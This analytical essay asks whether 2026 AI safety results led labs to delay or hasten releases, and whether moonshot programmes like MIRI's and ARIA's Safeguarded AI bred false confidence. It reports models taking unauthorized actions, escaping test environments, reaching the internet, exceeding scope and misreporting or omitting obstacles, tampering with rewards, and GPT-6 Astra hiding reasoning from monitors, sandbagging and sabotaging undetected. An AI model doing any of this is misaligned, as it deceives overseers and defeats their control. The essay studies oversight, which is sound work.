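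After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier training environments for several weeks. It told Axios that it paused training so it would have time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most training then resumed, though some environments stayed closed.

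Axios' article on what Anthropic did after the incidents also mentions that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says it made that move in early April, more than three months before it discovered the incidents in July, because its models and its internal use of agents were outgrowing its defences. An event study that counted the move as a reaction to the incidents would overstate how much bad news changed the company's behaviour.

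The July incidents exposed a weakness in the evidence that leaders had been using. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it added tests for the behaviour. Its leaders were too confident if they had treated clean audits as strong evidence that such behaviour was absent, but Anthropic's statement doesn't show how much weight anyone had put on the audits.

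In February, the same month that staff discarded three days of training, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. The revision dropped a commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outstripped Anthropic's ability to control them. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer stopped to add safety measures while others carried on, the world might become more dangerous.

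Pressure for the change began inside Anthropic about a year before it was made, and before the late-2025 audits that so encouraged Leike. This timing counts against the suspicion that good alignment results had made the pledge seem unnecessary. Competition explains the revision without any false belief about alignment, but Anthropic may instead have found the pledge too burdensome once it might have to keep it. The policy's wording was a poor guide to the company's conduct, since Anthropic suspended more training after dropping the pledge than its critics might have predicted, though it never stopped training altogether.

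### Releases that went ahead

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day the company released GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model had become harder to monitor. Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Astra could control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the score for control over written reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. This increase makes the text less reliable for catching misconduct, though Forkast describes it as an improvement.

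OpenAI gave several reasons for going ahead. The worrying results came mostly from tests in which researchers had instructed the model to evade them. Researchers had found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Astra also stayed within security limits more consistently than Sol overall, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often.

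The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks if the flags depend on what a model reveals. Suppose Sol seriously misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90% of those cases, but it catches only 60% of Astra's. Half as many flags for Astra would be 45, which implies 75 cases. Misbehaviour would then have fallen by a quarter rather than half, and missed cases would have risen from 10 to 30. The distortion may be much smaller, because monitors also see a model's actions, which are harder to disguise. But OpenAI had presented monitoring as a backup in case alignment failed, and its own tests showed that monitoring had become less reliable.

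The company made a similar choice in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for the cancelled update. According to the system card, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found the new model about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests. But it was better at evading monitoring in some tests, more likely to show signs of knowing that it was being tested, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The last tendency resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard, but outsiders cannot tell which without published scores for GPT-6.1.

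Commercial pressure had not gone away. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was days from listing its shares. A leader could have thought GPT-6.2 safe enough regardless of this pressure, or could have accepted a risk that she would have refused under less pressure.

The Pentagon's contract with xAI, announced soon after Grok's "MechaHitler" episode in July 2025, differs from the laboratory cases because the decision-maker was a customer and the finding was a public failure. The Pentagon offered OpenAI, Google and Anthropic contracts of the same size that summer, so officials had probably chosen xAI before the failure and at most decided that week not to cancel. They may have thought the incident irrelevant to military uses, wanted several suppliers, or wished to avoid a quarrel with Musk. They could have had any of these reasons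 without believing that alignment research had made Grok safe, so the case bears on the halt assumption much more than on either charge of false confidence.

### What the decisions imply for the halt assumption

The 2026 decisions provide a rough check on whether leaders delay when they understand a problem. The decisions show what leaders held back and how much progress they had made on each problem when they went ahead.

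| Known problem | What leaders held back | For how long | State of the problem when work went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models escaping test environments (OpenAI, summer) | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Better isolation and monitoring, with some work unfinished |
| Astra's skill at cyberattacks | Parts of its development, and its release | At most 27 days after the first public warning | Skill unchanged, but more safeguards and limited access |
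| A research model reaching the internet (OpenAI, September) | Training of the most capable models | 11 days | Training environments offline |
| GPT-6.1 exceeding its scope and misreporting its work | The release of that version | Permanently, with a replacement after about seven weeks | Replacement more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles |
| Training tasks that reward cheating (Anthropic, April) | Changes to training environments | About a month | Many repaired, but some flawed ones still in use |
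| Astra's reasoning becoming harder to monitor | Nothing | No delay | Under investigation |

Leaders stopped several times and made real sacrifices to do so, so the simplest objection to the halt assumption, that they never stop for anything, is wrong. But they mostly stopped for problems that engineers could do something about within weeks. The loss of monitorability was the only problem in the table that delayed nothing. It was also the only one for which OpenAI had no ready remedy, though OpenAI understood it well enough to describe it in detail on the day of the release.

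If that pattern is general, the assumption fails for the problems where it matters most, and making an illegible problem legible achieves less than Dai hopes. Leaders who wait only when the wait will be short would delay to fix a leaky test environment but go ahead despite an alignment problem that might take ten years to solve. Anthropic's policy revision is consistent with this, since the company said in advance that its rivals' conduct could be a reason not to stop.

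There are other ways to read the same six rows. OpenAI may have been ranking problems by severity, and thought the loss of monitorability was less dangerous than a model that attacks other companies. The list is also incomplete, which probably makes the laboratories look better than they should, because a company has good reason to announce a pause and much less reason to announce that it knew about a fault and carried on.

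### The missing comparison

Even if leaders always held back after a bad result, a good result need not bring a release forward, because safety work is only one of the things a release waits for:

release date = the latest of (safety work done, product finished, computing power available, launch approved).

If the safety work finishes on 6 November and the product on 17 November, finishing the safety work a week earlier would not bring the release forward. Dai's argument depends on cases in which the safety work finishes last, and outsiders rarely know whether it did.

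SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) documents OpenAI's response to a safety finding with unusually clear dates. SecureBio, an outside tester, received access to the model on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. With the outer safety filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and an updated version refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

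After a researcher found a fault, OpenAI fixed it and released the model within days, as Dai would predict. But every version with the full production safeguards had always refused these requests. Without the repair, OpenAI might still have released the model on 17 November, or it might have waited until Christmas. The dates cannot show which, because there was only one GPT-6.2 Astra and it was repaired before release.

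As GPT-6.1 shows, the research that repairs a fault is often the research that found it. If OpenAI had never tested whether the update stayed within its scope, it would presumably have released the update in the autumn. Testing led OpenAI to cancel it, and the replacement came out in November. Compared with doing no such research, finding and working on the fault delayed the release. Dai's argument compares solving a known problem with leaving it alone, and on that comparison solving it may well speed up the release. Both effects can be real, so a critic who claims that prosaic work has accelerated AI overall also has to count the delays it causes. The exception would be a delay over a fault so obvious that customers would have reported it in the first week.

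Settling the matter would require comparing pairs of similar, equally capable models that faced the same competition and had the same known problem, fixed in only one of each pair. If laboratories released the fixed models sooner, that would support Dai. Testing for false confidence as well would require the laboratory leaders' risk estimates for both models.

Laboratories can already build such pairs. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on 80 real training environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward, while the company's ordinary models did nothing as severe. Nobody would consider releasing the flawed model, but researchers could build a pair with a milder fault, remove the names from the two test reports, and ask the people who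 approve releases to propose a date and restrictions for each. They would be judging real evidence in the way they normally do, though they might be stricter about a release they knew would never happen.

### Comparing laboratories

Without such pairs, investigators might compare whole companies, looking for one that changed its safety effort while the others did not. The usual calculation is

effect = (change at the affected company) − (average change at the others).

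Suppose the average time between a model's completion and its release rose by 30 days at the affected company and by 20 days at other companies. The estimated effect would be 10 days, because the other 20 are attributed to changes across the whole industry.

The loss of OpenAI's Superalignment team looks like a good test of how safety research affects the pace of releases. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike as its leaders, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems within four years. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. If safety research speeds up releases by removing obstacles, losing the team should have slowed OpenAI down. If the research mostly raises alarms, OpenAI should have sped up, and if competition determines the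 pace of releases, that pace should have stayed the same.

Any of these results would be hard to interpret. The team worked mainly on systems that did not exist yet, while other staff tested the models about to be released, so its end might not have affected releases for years. Its closure may also have been a symptom of the company's priorities. Leike said when he left that safety had taken second place to products, and a company with those priorities might have hurried its releases even if the team had survived. The team is also a poor test of the case against moonshots, because although its promise of a solution in four years resembles the hopes that critics object to, it planned to get there by training current models to do alignment research.

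Leike then went to Anthropic, one of the companies an investigator would compare with OpenAI. If OpenAI's safety effort fell by ten units and four of them moved to Anthropic, comparing the changes at the two companies would show a gap of fourteen, although OpenAI lost only ten and the industry lost six. The same problem arises whenever researchers move between a few employers, as they often do.

The incidents of summer 2026 have the opposite defect, because they affected several companies at once. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure helped convince it to strengthen its own test environments. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies blamed their reinforcement learning environments and built similar tools to detect and stop dangerous activity. Subtracting Anthropic's reaction from OpenAI's would therefore remove much of the effect an investigator wanted to measure. A company with no incident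 of its own would be a better comparison, but its leaders also read about the incidents. If every laboratory trusts the same kind of audit, all of them may also be equally overconfident, and comparing them will not reveal it.

Small numbers set a harder limit. Suppose an investigator studies five companies, one of which disbanded its safety team, and finds that this company's releases sped up more than anyone else's. A permutation test asks how often such a result would occur by chance, by pretending that each of the other companies had been the affected one. If the disbanding had no effect, any of the five was equally likely to show the largest change, so the p-value is 1/5, or 0.2. It cannot go lower, however large the change. With *n* companies of which *k* are affected, the smallest possible p-value is

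1 / (the number of ways to choose *k* companies from *n*).

If two of five companies are affected, the lowest possible p-value is 1/10. If only one is affected, an investigator would need twenty companies to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, and there are not twenty leading AI laboratories. Counting forty releases instead of five companies would not help, because all releases from one company share the same leaders and change in policy.

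A company's safety effort depends partly on how capable its models are. A laboratory with a more capable model finds more dangers in it, hires more people to deal with them and has more to lose from an accident. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in August because Astra might be Critical. The companies that spend the most on safety may therefore also have the most dangerous models, even if their spending makes those models safer.

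Publication counts are the easiest measure of safety effort to collect. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 383 of the companies' 2,157 papers (about 18%) as safety and reliability research, compared with 13% of the universities' papers. They also found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to what happens once people use a product.

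Such counts can show which subjects a company publishes on and how that mix changes, but they are much worse at showing how hard it works on safety. Strauss and colleagues note that companies now keep more of their findings internal, so a falling count may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Their count also leaves out system cards, which are closer to release decisions than most papers are. Counts for small companies are low enough that a few authors changing jobs could alter them. After dividing credit for joint papers between institutions, Strauss and colleagues counted 64 papers on generative AI of every kind from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. A count of research papers would also miss Anthropic's move of 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April 2026, one of the largest shifts in safety effort that any laboratory has disclosed.

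## The records of fundamental research programmes

A theoretical programme's public record consists mostly of strategy statements, funding calls and budgets, since the programme has no model to release or hold back. Two programmes have published enough of these documents to test the claim that moonshots breed false confidence. They are the mathematical research of MIRI, which has long been pessimistic about alignment, and Safeguarded AI, which the British government funds. If the claim is right, we would expect to find that people stayed confident in such programmes after the programmes missed milestones, and that someone with power delayed a precaution while the work was under way.

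### MIRI's turn from theory to campaigning

In their best-known work, MIRI's researchers studied how an ideal reasoner would think and decide, hoping this would help them predict how a very capable AI system would behave, and align it. One result, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. MIRI also had a machine learning agenda, which it later gave less priority, and another agenda that it kept private. There is no obvious date by which researchers would have failed at a goal like understanding ideal reasoning, and a good theorem can bring them closer to it without showing how much work remains.

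In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) nevertheless called it "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. That April, MIRI told newsletter readers that its top priority was now public communication and policy, though it would keep supporting some technical research. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

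This counts against the idea that theorists keep taking comfort in their own theories. MIRI's researchers had more reason than almost anyone to keep believing in fundamental work, yet their organisation eventually asked governments to stop AI development. MIRI offered little reassurance even before that change. In an earlier forum discussion, one of its staff summarised Yudkowsky's view: nothing in the field, including MIRI's own work, had made much difference relative to the size of the problem.

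But the charge of false confidence is about people with power, and MIRI doesn't train models or pass laws. If a donor or an official once felt reassured because clever mathematicians were working on alignment, MIRI's later alarm cannot show what that person did in the meantime.

MIRI's earlier hopes might also have delayed its own campaign. In the newsletter, MIRI explained its new strategy by saying it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop. It added in the January update that events such as the release of ChatGPT seemed to have made many groups more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI's years of theory probably delayed the campaign very little if it had been waiting for an audience, but may have delayed it by years if it had been waiting for the theory to work. Both reasons appeared at about the same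 time, so we can't separate their effects using the announcements. Minutes or letters from the 2010s showing why MIRI's leaders did not campaign for a halt then would be much better evidence.

An organisation's hopes can also affect it after they fade, through the staff it hired. One reader who welcomed MIRI's announcement wondered whether its staff could move to policy work, since MIRI may have recruited them for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment. This was only a guess, but hiring for a research bet that fails could slow the work that replaces it.

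### What Safeguarded AI set out to do

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has budgeted £59 million for the Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after a proof that it was safe enough. The thesis kept the world model, specification and verifier of Guaranteed Safe AI, but gave much of the work to AI models. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification, which people would then audit. Others would search for proofs, which a simple, separately verified program would check. A training process would turn a powerful AI model into an autonomous system whose behaviour is relatively easy to verify.

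A specification might require that

P(the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

The proof would then show that the chance of such harm was at most one in 10,000, provided that the mathematical model was right. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate the method by the end of the programme in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use could be worth billions of pounds.

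Dalrymple wrote that a model's clean record in evaluations gives "very little confidence" that it is safe, and that existing techniques cannot ensure safety even in combination. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the position paper for the wider approach, also argues that the main alternatives are inadequate. Either document would have given an official reasons to be more careful with current models. But an official who saw only the publicity might have reacted differently, because ARIA told the public that it was aiming for the kind of guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

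The programme's theory of how hope would change behaviour was nearly the opposite of the critics' theory. In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple (2024) describes a simplified game in which the leading players decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with proven safety bounds. The players currently expect this route to take about 30 years of research and to deliver 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI, so none of them wants to commit to it. A successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, which in his model makes it rational for all the players to accept the restriction together.

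Hope for a proof could therefore make leaders more or less cautious. A leader who expects a safe method in 13 years might agree to wait for it, or might decide that present rules aren't worth the trouble. The choice depends on what the leader gives up while waiting, which is the use of unconstrained superhuman AI in Dalrymple's game and a safeguard in the critics' account.

### Whether a proof can cover the real world

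Dickson's objection that a proof covers a model and not the world is still the strongest technical criticism of the approach. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* extends it to measurement. Even a perfect model of how a virus affects the body would need data about the body's initial state. A years-long Google project mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which people still had to correct by hand. Some harms are also hard to define. A real photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so it isn't clear what it would mean to prove that a chatbot cannot spread misinformation. Dickson adds that makers of drones and DNA synthesisers would profit from physical safety proofs today, but that nobody has them.

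Supporters reply that a model can be true without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction can be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature or the full starting state of the system. Engineers can also leave out detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. If the real system departs from the model's predictions, a monitor can detect this and hand control to a simpler, more cautious backup.

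The reply answers part of the criticism. Dickson says that supporters mostly want guaranteed failure rates of zero, but in the thesis Dalrymple had already asked for a bound on a probability, such as one in 10,000. Broad but true limits also seem realistic for a power grid, where engineers know which quantities matter and can switch to a backup. They help much less with misinformation, which nobody can specify well, or with a released pathogen, which no backup controller can recall. The table-tennis simulation had no certified limit on its errors, so it shows that a rough model can be useful but not that anyone can prove a limit on such a model's errors.

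Somebody must still judge whether the model is right, which was Hatfield-Dodds's objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Let *p* be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the model is sound, and *q* the chance that the model is unsound. If the worst happens whenever the model is unsound, the total risk is at most

(1 − q) × p + q.

With *p* at 0.01% and *q* at 1%, the limit on the total risk is about 1.01%, or a hundred times the proven figure. An official who knew only the 0.01% could be badly overconfident. The supporters' best answer is that every safety method depends on assumptions that might be false, and that with this one they are at least written down where other people can check them. That would help only an official who asks about *q*.

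### How the plan changed

ARIA invited bids in April 2025 for the machine learning part of the programme. It intended to give £18 million, about 30% of the total budget, to one non-profit. According to ARIA's call for the main phase, the winner would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 and report against a list of technical milestones.

ARIA stopped the competition before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple wrote that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon appear anyway, and that he would probably have selected nobody. He recalled that ARIA's chief technology officer then suggested stopping the competition immediately.

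ARIA announced in a mid-2026 version of its *Safeguarded AI* page that it had dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, succeeded him as director. In May 2026 Ammann published a second thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*, which set out the new plan.

| Aim in 2024 | What ARIA did | Position in late 2026 |
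|---|---|---|
| Build tools for writing models and checking proofs | Expanded the work and added the £18 million | Under way, and due to end in 2027 |
| Train a useful AI system with proven safety limits | Stopped the competition before choosing a team | Cancelled |
| Put a gatekeeper into use in a critical physical system | Let the early projects finish but cancelled the next phase | Mostly replaced by cybersecurity |
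| Help create a global consensus that powerful AI should run behind gatekeepers | Judged a timely consensus less likely | Replaced by making society more resilient |

Critics of moonshots would expect some of this. They predict that confidence will survive the loss of a central part of the plan and shift to a new goal. When ARIA cancelled the machine learning work, it said that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged".

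Other parts of the record count against the charge. ARIA said that rapid progress had falsified one of its hypotheses, that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. Ammann wrote publicly that the programme had become less hopeful about international agreement. The end date has stayed at 2027, whereas a programme that relied on postponing its results would be expected to ask for more time. ARIA has also moved money to work that it thinks can help sooner.

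The team that would have had to meet the cancelled milestones never started, so the programme did not exactly miss them. This makes the original idea harder to judge. If ARIA had funded the team and it had failed, outsiders would have learned something about whether anyone can train a useful AI system with proven limits. Instead, they have learned mainly that AI progressed faster than ARIA expected. ARIA would have been about as likely to cancel whether or not gatekeepers could work, so the cancellation should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance that they can.

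In one early applications project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses. The team was still working with companies to build and test systems. This is useful preparation, but it is a long way from an AI system that runs a supply chain under a proven limit on harm.

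ARIA's new plan has a stronger precedent. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had already funded formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, that withstood sustained attacks on real machines such as a crewed helicopter. In September 2026 ARIA opened a rolling call for teams to build security software whose main properties a machine can prove. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each system.

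Ammann also acknowledges that the programme's benefits from AI depend on how aligned and reliable AI systems are. She lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme's tools are meant to catch errors without blind trust in the AI that writes the proofs, but how fast the programme progresses now depends partly on whether prosaic alignment succeeds. An official who is reassured by Safeguarded AI may therefore be relying on both kinds of research.

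### Whether anyone relaxed because of a programme

Supporting the charge would require a case in which an official or a laboratory used the promise of a proof as a reason to do without a safeguard now. The programmes' own papers are unlikely to record one. ARIA, for example, would have no reason to record that a minister had dropped an audit rule because of its research, and might never know. Ministerial briefings, budget negotiations and company risk memos would be better evidence, but most of these stay private. Whether such a case exists is an open question.

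Dalrymple's thesis is weak evidence that few leaders were relying on proofs in 2024. He wrote that most people thought quantitative safety guarantees were impossible, or too slow and costly to be worth pursuing. If leaders shared that view, they can't have taken much comfort from the programme when it began. But ARIA exists to fund work that others neglect, so programme directors like Dalrymple have a reason to emphasise how neglected their areas are.

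A search of public documents that found nothing would also prove little. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a moonshot has led some official to drop a precaution. If that had happened, a public document might mention it 10% of the time, and if it hadn't, a document might wrongly suggest it 1% of the time. Finding no such document would lower the 30% to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.27 / 0.963,

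or about 28%. If public documents would have revealed a real case 60% of the time, the same empty search would lower the estimate to about 15%. Critics of moonshots therefore shouldn't treat the silence as suspicious, and supporters shouldn't treat it as a defence.

ARIA says that if the programme succeeds, people will be able to use AI safely in areas that now require a human to oversee each step. Removing that oversight after a sound proof could be reasonable, or it could be offsetting. Removing it would show the false confidence that critics describe only if an organisation did so because it expected a proof that hadn't arrived.

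### Displaced money and people

A moonshot could also do harm by taking resources from other safety work. This could happen without false confidence, but a funder who overrates a programme's chances would probably give it too many resources.

It is hard to say where the £59 million for Safeguarded AI would otherwise have gone. ARIA funds research in many sciences, so the alternative may have been a programme in another field. Dalrymple described the work as complementary to that of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which informs present policy, while ARIA looks for methods that might be useful in three to ten years. This was a statement of intent, and it doesn't show whether ministers would have given the institute more money if ARIA had never started the programme. Records of the proposals that ARIA turned down in favour of this one would help show what else it might have funded.

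The use of people's time is slightly easier to trace. Before ARIA cancelled the machine learning competition, it funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full bids. That is up to 17.5 team-months spent competing for an award that nobody won. ARIA paid the teams, and they may have produced ideas they can use elsewhere, but the competition still diverted skilled labour.

The cancellation also created a small natural experiment, since the teams lost their chance at £18 million mainly because ARIA's plans had changed. If most of them spent 2026 testing and training current models for safety, the programme would probably have kept the winner away from prosaic work. If they returned to academic mathematics or ordinary software, it would have displaced little prosaic work. With at most five teams, the evidence would be only suggestive.

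The evidence about MIRI is older and more personal. In the same forum discussion, an alignment researcher complained that MIRI's prestige led newcomers to believe they needed advanced mathematics to do anything useful. He had mentored three people who thought so and had to persuade them otherwise. He also believed that MIRI's apparent contempt for experiments had put machine learning researchers off alignment altogether. He later added that he had written out of frustration and had stated impressions as facts. A MIRI employee denied that MIRI was contemptuous of experiments, saying that it paid for some outside research and employed Hubinger, who later joined Anthropic. Three anecdotes cannot show how many people MIRI discouraged, and they leave out anyone who came to alignment because of MIRI and then did practical work, as Hubinger did.

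### Why the charges are not equally testable

Prosaic results quickly reach the people who decide whether to release a model, because the same company often produces the results and makes the decision. An investigator can sometimes place the finding, the repair and the release decision on a single timeline, as with SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The clearest dates in Safeguarded AI's public history are the first thesis in February 2024, the cancellation in November 2025 and the new thesis in May 2026. All three announced plans, mainly to researchers who might apply for money, and the heads of AI laboratories had no particular reason to act on them. If the programme has made anyone overconfident, it is most likely funders and researchers, whose choices may take years to affect an AI system.

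With so few dates, coincidence is hard to rule out. If a government weakened an AI safety rule at a random time in the 33 months from February 2024 to November 2026, the chance that it did so within a month after one of the three announcements would be about 3/33, or 9%. A single match would therefore be interesting but could easily be luck. The event critics care about most, a government's decision not to adopt an audit rule, would also be hard to date because governments don't announce such decisions.

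Prosaic research has the opposite difficulty, because laboratories publish encouraging results so often that almost any release will follow one within a month. Such timing is therefore not useful evidence. But an investigator has enough results to compare strong ones with weak ones, and successes with failures, which would reveal little with only three announcements.

Prosaic work produces more events to document than fundamental work does, and this can distort the dispute. Anyone who counts documented examples of false confidence will find more against prosaic work, partly for this reason. The same charge against fundamental research may look weaker because there are fewer events to document, or it may survive without good evidence because so little can contradict it.

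ARIA's cybersecurity projects could narrow the gap a little. If each cycle ends with an attack on verified software, the programme will have a dated record of successes and failures, and investigators could check whether officials change their plans after either. But those results will concern the security of particular programs, so an official could react sensibly to all of them and still put too much faith in a future proof that advanced AI is safe.
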